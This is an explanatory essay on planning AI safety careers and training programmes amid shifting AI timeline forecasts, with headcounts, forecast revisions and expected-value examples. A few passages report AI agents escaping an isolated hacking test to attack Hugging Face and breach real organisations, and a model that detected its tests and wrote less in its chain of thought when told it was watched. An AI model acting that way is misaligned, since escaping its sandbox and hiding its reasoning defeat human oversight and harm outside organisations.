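# Planning AI safety careers and field-building under uncertainty: changing risk forecasts and counterfactual impact

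## What field-building in AI safety is, and what a career decision has to estimate

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field test AI systems for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make those systems do what their makers intend, and press governments and companies to adopt rules. They work at AI safety organisations, which are employers, or teams within an employer, whose stated purpose is to reduce that harm. This includes both a charity with three staff and a safety team inside a company such as Google DeepMind. Field-building enlarges or improves this workforce by recruiting, training, advising, funding and connecting people.

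People who want to join the field and people who run training programmes both have to plan around two things that nobody can observe: how the risk from AI will develop and what would have happened without them.

### The jobs

Technical research employs the most people. Some researchers work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. Others write evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or will misbehave when it has the chance. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits, specialise in evaluations, and the British government runs its own AI Security Institute. Much of the daily work is ordinary software engineering, because experiments on AI models need a lot of supporting code.

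Policy work is more varied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and individuals have published about hiring in the field, includes legal research, lobbying, compliance and drafting internal rules at AI companies in this category. Many of these jobs are tied to a place. Someone who works on American policy will probably have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

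Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and events. Organisations can usually hire people from outside the field for finance and legal work, but programme management tends to need someone who already knows the field.

Grantmakers decide which projects get money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, that there are only 30 to 60 of them worldwide. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if the total is only 200 million dollars and there are 60 grantmakers, each directs more than 3 million dollars a year on average.

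Field-builders have no standard job. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives examples such as writing and teaching a curriculum, matching newcomers with mentors, and managing researchers so that they stay productive. Its main argument for this path is that an hour of good field-building may produce many hours of research or policy work by other people.

### Who steers people into them

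80,000 Hours, one of the main career advisers, publishes guides to career paths, keeps a job board and talks to people one to one. Successif and High Impact Professionals do similar work for people with experience in other industries. University groups reach people earlier, and Kairos trains the students who run them. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses. *Field Building Projects*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a mixture of workshops, competitions, fellowships and online resources, intended partly to lower barriers to entry.

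A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually mentored programme, and many people enter the field through one. MATS, among the best known, began as a part-time project by Stanford students and trains researchers. GovAI and IAPS run policy fellowships, and Tarbell runs one for journalists. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, expect about 2,000 people to go through research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 to go through all other fellowships. Several programmes now exist for people changing careers in mid-life. Larkin (2026) lists current programmes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* and notes that most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Application windows are short, and by October 2026 applications had already closed for many of the coming winter's cohorts.

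Funders support most of this work, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. It also surveyed several hundred people in the field, and more than 60 per cent named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This is decent evidence that the projects influence people, but weaker evidence that they enlarge the field, because someone who benefited greatly from a fellowship might have entered the field without it. The survey also could not reach people who were put off by a bad first encounter.

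### How many people there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a single volunteer effort, gives the most detailed public count. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work in the field, 1,100 in total. (Two half-time workers make one full-time equivalent.) His estimate for 2022 was 400. He fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to the number of technical staff, which doubles it roughly every three and a half years.

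McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at each one's website, team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he describes as an intuitive guess at the number of staff. One version of his post lists 604 technical staff and 500 others, and the other lists 620 and 489, so both total about 1,100.

Readers found errors in both directions. One pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on the same problems under another label, and McAleese agreed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which he had put at 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. Another reader noticed that the figures for past years had risen between the 2022 and 2025 editions, and inferred that the true number of technical staff might be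 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people. However, the newer model gives every organisation its present size in every year since its founding. This inflates the figures for early years, so only part of their rise could come from finding people who had been missed.

The count looks least reliable for the AI companies. McAleese counts 25 safety staff at OpenAI, 15 of them technical. Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a much higher figure, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary. It reports that she counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with around 200 at OpenAI alone. OpenAI's safety staff is unlikely to have grown eightfold in six months, so McAleese and Olson almost certainly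 define a safety job differently.

The figures for BlueDot Impact are similarly hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now have full-time AI safety roles and, citing McAleese, that the whole field had passed 1,000 people by 2025. If both figures were based on the same definition, nearly everyone in AI safety would have taken a BlueDot course. That can't be right, so either BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese leaves out or the field is much larger than his total.

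Nobody seems to have published a full count since. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, compiled in late April 2026, reports an unsuccessful search for a reliable headcount for that year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has said in an undated comment that the organisation commissioned newer estimates, which remain unpublished, and that he is confident the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. The figure of 1,100 is best read as a rough count of staff at dedicated organisations, while the wider field plausibly includes a few thousand people. Either number is small next to the AI industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States alone since 2010.

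### An engineer with three options

Ruth is an invented example. She is 40, has written and maintained large software systems for fifteen years, and earns 200,000 dollars a year at a company unrelated to AI safety. She has read enough to be worried about advanced AI. She can stay where she is and give 40,000 dollars a year to AI safety organisations. She can apply for AI safety jobs now, as an engineer with no research record. Or she can train for three years, through a degree in machine learning or a series of fellowships, and then apply as a researcher.

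Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he had turned down a software job at Amazon with a salary of nearly $200,000 to take a fellowship with the AI safety non-profit Pivotal at a third of the pay. Skye Gunasekaran, who was at the same gathering as Khoriaty, was having doubts about her plan to do a doctorate.

Five terms make Ruth's problem easier to state.

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, or to take control from people if it were misaligned. One example would be an AI system that could do the work of most scientists and engineers. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) compares transformative AI to the plough and the steam engine.

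A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Ruth might think there is a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2040, leaving a 40 per cent chance that it comes later or never.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ruth has a 5 per cent chance of getting a job in which she would do as much good as a million-dollar donation, and a rejection is worth nothing. Her application then has the expected value of a 50,000-dollar donation, minus the value of the time it takes.

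Marginal value is the value of one more unit of something, given what is already there. If a team of ten engineers has only one manager, who is overloaded, an eleventh engineer may add much less than the average of the first ten.

Career capital is anything that increases what a person can do later, such as skills, credentials, contacts and savings. Ruth's includes fifteen years of engineering experience and enough savings to live on while she retrains.

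### The two estimates

With these terms her question takes a definite form. For each option she wants to know

expected difference = Σ p(s) × [G(s) − A(s)]

where s runs over the ways the future might go, p(s) is the probability of each, G(s) is the good that comes about in that future if she takes the option, and A(s) is the good that would have come about anyway. The probabilities are her estimate of how the risk will develop. The subtraction is her estimate of what would happen without her, and the result is her counterfactual impact. It can be negative, if the work does harm or if she does it worse than someone else would have.

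The first estimate matters most obviously for the training option. Three years of study would leave Ruth one year of skilled work before transformative AI if it arrives in four years, and twelve if it arrives in fifteen. People who know the technology well do not agree on the size of the danger, let alone its date. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called fears of existential risk overblown. Ruth cannot settle that argument before she chooses, so she has to assign probabilities to several futures and pick a plan that does tolerably well across them.

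The second estimate can change which option ranks higher even if the forecast stays the same. Suppose an AI safety job would produce 10 units of good a year if Ruth took it and 8 if the next candidate did, so she would add only 2 by taking it. If her 40,000 dollars would pay for 3 units of work that no other donor would have funded, donating does more good, even though the job looked more than three times as good. This calculation leaves out the value of what the displaced candidate does instead. It also depends heavily on the gap between the two candidates, which 80,000 Hours thinks is often large because some jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a few have what the employer needs.

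She also can't make the two estimates separately, because other people will behave differently if AI looks more dangerous or earns its makers more money. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that a stock-market flotation of Anthropic, which would make many of its staff rich, could bring a surge of donations to AI safety. Ruth's 40,000 dollars would then probably matter less, because larger donors would already have funded the best projects, but her work might matter more, because AI safety organisations would have money for new posts and need people to fill them.

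The organisers of a training programme use the same formula, but for many people instead of one. They have to guess what the field will need by the time their students are ready for jobs. For example, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports strong demand for information security skills and very few programmes that teach them, but adds that the value of a new programme depends on how much security work AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos come to do themselves. If a course takes a year to set up and another year to teach, its organisers have to predict how much of that work AI models will be doing two years later.

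The programme also has to guess what its students would have done without it. 80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni in the field about 10 per cent more likely to join, and concludes that BlueDot's team of seven added the equivalent of almost 100 careers. This calculation is correct if "10 per cent" means ten percentage points, so that each of these people had a 90 per cent chance of joining anyway. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the same alumni would amount to 20 careers at 2 per cent or 300 at 30 per cent. The figure a programme can most easily collect is the number of alumni in AI safety jobs, which is the same in all three cases.

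## Why career advice about AI risk goes out of date

Students who are good at mathematics and worried about AI are often advised to do a doctorate in machine learning and then join a safety team. Whether this advice suits a student depends partly on the student and partly on five assumptions about the world, any of which can become false before the student finishes the thesis.

| Subject | What the recommendation assumes | Better advice if the assumption fails |
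|---|---|---|
| Timing | Transformative AI arrives well after the student graduates | Take the most useful job available now |
| Dangers | The main danger is misaligned AI, and machine learning research can reduce it | If the bigger danger is a small group using AI to seize power, study law or politics |
| Tasks | Safety teams still need people to design and run experiments | Learn to direct and check research that AI systems carry out |
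| Employers and laws | Safety teams exist, hire graduates and influence their companies | Work for an outside evaluator, a regulator or a campaign |
| Skills | Few people can do this kind of research | Train for whatever the field lacks, such as management |

Suppose each of the five assumptions has an 85 per cent chance of still holding at the end of a five-year doctorate. If they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent. But fast progress in AI would both shorten the time the student has and automate the student's tasks, so the assumptions are linked. This raises the chance that all five hold, to at most 85 per cent. One failed assumption need not ruin the plan, since a graduate whose speciality has become common can often move to a related one.

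### When transformative AI arrives

A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2024 will finish in 2029. Since that student started, AI forecasters have changed their predicted dates several times, some to later and some to earlier, and they are not all predicting the same event.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers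 and no AI. The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts of "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a set list of tests. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. They gave their view in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) and revised it in early 2026.

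| Date of change | Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 80,000 Hours | AGI | Plausible by 2030 | Plausible within a decade, and likelier in 2030–35 than before |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 | Median mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | Median April 2027 (in August 2025) | Median August 2028 |
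| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and the Metaculus users revised their forecasts in opposite directions, but the forecasts don't contradict each other because they are about different events. An AI company could lay off its engineers before any single system passed the Metaculus tests, or long afterwards.

Forecasts are easy to misread even when nobody has revised them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who took the title to mean an even chance of AGI by 2027 had based their plans on a misreading of the forecast.

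The April changes came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. AI Futures Project had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months for this length. After new models arrived, Kokotajlo put it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task that an automated coder would need to complete reliably from three years to one, because he was impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, lowering this requirement alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months. One of the forecasters called the biggest difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland, apart from their explicit assumptions, "a pure vibes-level difference".

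Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had to revise her forecasts even faster. On 14 January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, she guessed that the record at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. Within seven weeks, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

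By August the forecasters had found another method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to time horizons. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. If u is the speed-up today, U the speed-up at which AI could replace them, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles, then

months remaining = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's middle guesses were a speed-up of 2 today (u), a target speed-up of 20 (U) and a doubling time of 5 months (d). These give about 21 months, or May 2028. Using the 3.6-month doubling time that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic staff moves the date to November 2027. Setting today's speed-up to 1.04 instead, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered possible, moves it to spring 2030. The same model therefore gives dates two and a half years apart,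 depending on inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

The August update also changed the forecasts to assume that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Students need to know when AI will actually arrive, so those who think a slowdown is likely have to add time to these figures.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had studied internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80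 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that level by that month had been less than 4 per cent. Most of their new calculations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

It is unclear how much one study of one company should change a forecast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

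The technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the method altogether. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on real work, where AI manages far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and he thinks the gap is widening. This is the right kind of evidence, but it includes little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has not released comparable data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi takes short timelines seriously but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

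The November forecasts are a good reason to take 2027 seriously, though not to treat it as settled. They are still a large change for the student who will graduate in 2029. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder fell just after the student's graduation. By the end of the year, he expected a more capable system about two years before graduation.

### Which tasks still need people

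METR's report also bears on whether a safety team will need the student's work. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is far above the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress. People may overestimate their own gains, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for computers to finish an experiment. Humans remained in charge of the research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

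People still contribute research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, and a doctorate largely trains people in it. However, AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. The tests covered only tasks with verifiable answers, so they don't show that the model can choose a good thesis topic. Still, the results make it risky to assume that research taste will remain a human speciality until 2029.

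Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in an interview with Qureshi, recorded in May 2026, that partial automation need not reduce the demand for people. Radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images. If AI doubles their speed at that third and changes nothing else, the same work takes 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 of the time, and output rises by 20 per cent. A hospital might respond by hiring more radiologists, and their employment has grown. Cash machines halved the staff that each American bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open. The total number of tellers rose for twenty years and fell only when smartphones let people bank without a branch.

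Something similar could happen in alignment research. AI systems will probably first take over the tasks that have a clear score, such as making a deception test more accurate on known examples. More of the remaining human work would then be deciding whether the test measures deception at all. This judgment matters more when AI does the research, because a system with the wrong aims might produce misleading evidence about its successor. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A student who has learned to find faults in other people's experiments may therefore keep a useful job for longer than one who has mainly learned to run them. But if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, either job could be short-lived.

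### Dangers, employers and laws

Todd told Qureshi that misalignment and loss of control were probably still the most important and neglected risks from AI. He also listed problems where a machine learning doctorate helps much less. Work on concentration of power needs social scientists and people who understand geopolitics, and protection against engineered pandemics mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. By September 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* also included the moral status of digital minds and space governance.

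The dangers that technical safety researchers work on have also changed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on a computer with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills that was supposed to be isolated. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Safety teams now need people who can build test environments that agents cannot escape, and people who can reconstruct from the logs what hundreds of agents did.

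Two established research methods, testing a model's safety and reading its chain of thought (the written log of its reasoning), have also become less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of Astra, an OpenAI model, which could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less there. A thesis that relies on either method may be partly out of date by the time an examiner reads it.

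The same tests raise doubts about how much influence a safety team has. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. But according to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, OpenAI had also changed its rules so it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. An October post in the archive of 80,000 Hours (2026) accused the company of firing three people who were working on ways to monitor its models. Company safety teams can still be useful, but a job on one no longer guarantees a say in what the company does.

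Meanwhile, outside evaluators have gained access to AI companies. McCandlish wrote that placing independent evaluators inside Anthropic, separate from METR's study, was part of the company's commitment to slow the pace of development. Rodriguez writes in *It's still up to us in 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting outsiders see what they are doing and test their models. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such reviews require technical knowledge and enough independence to disagree with the company that grants access.

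This work needs more staff than it has. Todd said that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects and could take on one or two each quarter. At that rate, the list would take roughly four to seven and a half years.

New laws could create more jobs, though probably of a different kind. California already requires the biggest AI companies to publish how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Companies need compliance staff to write those reports, and officials and researchers need to read them critically. If a law also required companies to let outside auditors inspect them, the auditors would need many more people with METR's skills. Congress also has several proposals to slow frontier AI. A student choosing a degree can't know which of them will pass, and the outcome could matter more for some careers than another year of research experience.

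### The case of information security

Sensible career advice can become uncertain without anyone having made a mistake. One example is the advice to work in information security, the protection of computer systems and data from theft and attack. Respondents to a 2023 survey of the AI safety field's needs often named security experts as particularly scarce. By April 2026, nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. AI models have since become very good at hacking, which makes the advice less certain.

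Two forecasts are plausible. In the first, models find and repair weaknesses so cheaply that companies need few human specialists. In the second, models make attacks so cheap that companies need more people to oversee defences, investigate intrusions and decide which systems an AI agent may enter. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, which favours the second forecast in the short run. Routine testing for known weaknesses looks like a much riskier career than designing a company's defences.

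Programmes have kept investing in security. Larkin lists M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals, among the additions of November 2026. This fits a wider shift in employers' demand towards senior staff. Security may well remain a good choice for someone with ten years' experience but become risky for a beginner who would need three years to qualify.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

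80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its advice on what to do about them has changed much more.

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AI because it considered AGI by 2030 plausible (Bowerman 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It kept its older articles online but largely stopped producing new work on unrelated causes. A reader, untanglerfish, asked it to commit in advance to conditions for reversing the change. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours had promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing but did not name any.

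The page used the phrase "AGI by 2030" through January 2026. The organisation then changed it to "within the next decade". It now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gave neither period a probability above 50%. This revision made doing a doctorate look slightly better.

In May Todd set out three scenarios for Qureshi, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone had to bet on the shortest timeline. He stressed that AI safety needed operations staff, communicators and policy people as well as researchers. He thought many people could move into such jobs within a few months with a short course, a portfolio project and a lot of conversations with employers.

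By autumn the organisation's advice had become urgent. In October it published advice for AI company staff whose projects might be out of date, and told them to move immediately if they had a better opportunity to delay or prevent disaster. On 30 November Luisa Rodriguez, a host of its podcast, asked listeners outside the field to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. When people asked her whether to switch, she used to answer "Yeah, maybe". She now believed humanity might have only a year to act, though she admitted it might have longer.

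Rodriguez relayed three priorities from Claire Zabel, who leads work on short timelines at Coefficient Giving: influence AI companies, change policy that can move quickly, or do safety research that pays off soon. A five-year doctorate fits none of them. Rodriguez also repeated Zabel's calculation that if switching takes three months, a person with a year left has nine useful months and loses more than a tenth of them by waiting one month. With ten years left, the same person would lose less than 1 per cent.

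Within a single year, 80,000 Hours moved its stated date for AGI later, and then its podcast host, Rodriguez, told people to act as though they might have a year. Rodriguez was giving her own view, and the organisation may not have adopted a new forecast. Still, someone who read the site in February and again in December would have come away with very different plans each time.

Some people in the field think their colleagues have adjusted too slowly. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that most nontechnical AI safety workers are pursuing plans that are unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. He suggests they press AI companies to slow down, lobby California's government, or prepare to lobby Washington after a severe incident. Because this advice is designed for one-year timelines, it may be useless by the end of 2027.

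### Which advice lasts

Career advice goes out of date fastest when it names a specific skill, employer or research agenda. "Learn to test models for deception", "join OpenAI's safety team" and "lobby California" each depend on facts that can change within months. Advice about personal fit lasts longer because it depends on the person. Somebody who hates solitary work and explains difficult ideas well will probably still be like that in 2029, even if the evidence about AI risk has changed by then.

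Even advice to build general skills can go out of date. "Learn to program" was very general advice, but programming is now among the first skills that AI is taking over. Todd gave Qureshi more specific criteria for choosing skills: they should be hard for AI to automate fully, make AI more useful, or produce something society could use much more of. Managing people in a messy organisation fits the first criterion well. Reviewing AI-written code fits the second well, and Todd says that engineers who do it are busier and more valuable than ever.

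He adds that people should start from what is valuable now. A student who could become a consultant should not retrain as a plumber just because plumbing is harder to automate, since the pay gap may take many years to close. He would rather people keep moving to the most valuable work of the moment than look for a permanently safe occupation.

The advice to "do what suits you and build general skills" can help someone choose between specific options, although on its own it rules out almost nothing. A student could use it to defend a doctorate, a policy fellowship or another year of travelling. For Ruth, the software engineer with three options, personal fit counts against three years of training for a research job she has never tried, unless a short project shows that she is unusually good at it. Todd's tests change what she should look for in another of her options, because they favour reviewing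 AI-written code or managing engineers over writing more code herself.

She can't learn from them whether METR is hiring, or whether a salary would do more good than her donations. She needs current facts for that. Todd suggests two questions to ask people at organisations she might join: how could she help with the skills she has, and what should she do in the next three months to become the best candidate? The answers will date quickly, so asking the same questions a year later will be just as useful.

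## Choosing between fast and slow career paths when timelines are uncertain

Even if Ruth finds out exactly what employers want, she still has to decide whether to start work now or train for three years first. The better choice depends on when transformative AI arrives, which she can't know. But she can work out how well each plan would do for several possible arrival dates, and give more weight to the dates she thinks are more likely.

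### A worked example

The planner lists a few dates on which transformative AI might arrive, gives each a probability, and estimates how much good each career path would have done by each date. A path's expected value is the sum of its estimates, each weighted by the probability of its date.

Suppose that transformative AI will arrive in 3, 10 or 25 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that work done after it arrives has no value. Someone on the fast path produces one unit of good a year from the start. Someone on the slow path produces nothing for five years, while studying or working up to a senior post, and then produces two units a year.

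| Years until arrival | Probability | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 25 | 40 |
| Expected total | | 12.4 | 16 |

The slow path wins by 3.6 units, despite a 30 per cent chance that it achieves nothing at all.

The ten-year case doesn't affect the comparison, because both paths produce 10 units in it. In the three-year case the fast path is 3 units ahead, an expected lead of 0.9 units after weighting by probability. In the 25-year case the slow path is 15 units ahead, an expected lead of 4.5 units. At these probabilities, the fast path comes out ahead only if work in the three-year case counts more than 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 times as much as work in the other cases. Without that extra weight, it would come out ahead if the probability of the three-year case rose above about 68 per cent, with the other two keeping their relative odds.

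More generally, if preparation takes d years and then makes a person m times as productive, it pays off when transformative AI arrives later than

m × d / (m − 1) years from now.

Five years of preparation that doubles a person's output breaks even ten years after the preparation starts. If output triples, it breaks even after seven and a half years. A six-month course that raises output by only 20 per cent breaks even after three years, so even people with quite short timelines can have good reason to take a short course.

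Ruth's training would take three years. With the same dates and probabilities, she could expect to work for 9.4 years as a researcher, or 12.4 years as an engineer if she started now. Training would be the better choice if it made each year of her work about a third more valuable. But she might not get a research job. If her chance is 60 per cent, and she would otherwise take the engineering job she could get now, each year of research would have to be about 53 per cent more valuable than a year of engineering to justify the training.

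The example may undervalue late work, because governments and companies may make some of their most important decisions about AI in the years just after it becomes transformative. If work stayed useful for five years after transformative AI arrived, the totals would be 17.4 for the fast path and 24.8 for the slow one, which would roughly double the slow path's lead.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

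Toby Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative and wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, rather than have short or long timelines, and plan for the whole range.

The first of his two reasons is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to believe that many equally informed people are almost certainly wrong.

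The other reason is that the experts are unsure. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people regard as a champion of short timelines. When Ord was writing in March, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

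Ord divided this forecast by American presidential terms. It gave a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because career plans should mostly have their effect before AI reaches it. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now, which leaves a one in ten chance that it arrives sooner and the same chance that it arrives later.

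Ord then applies the forecast to writing a book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would have had without that risk. He had once decided there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

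The same calculation with Kokotajlo's March forecast is less comforting. A project that pays off in January 2033, after the next presidential term, would keep 37 per cent of its value, so it would have to be 2.7 times as good as a project that pays off at once. That is hard to achieve, but some projects would do it.

The 80 per cent figure assumes that the whole benefit comes at the five-year mark, which suits a book better than a career. An official who starts at the bottom of a ministry may do her most important work twelve years later, and on Ord's median forecast that work keeps only half its value.

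Ord gives examples of slow projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field he called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in that field. These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Ord does not count the organisations that closed or the books that nobody read.

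He accepts that early work has another advantage, because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. In some cases he thinks this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Taking both into account, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be best about half the time. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a lot of value and stay ahead. His guess also implies that in the other half of cases, people should switch to something faster.

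Ord also advises choosing a slow path that depends as little as possible on the companies and politicians who matter today. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading AI companies may be different, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Eight years spent learning how international agreements work would probably keep more of their value after such changes than eight years spent getting close to one company's management.

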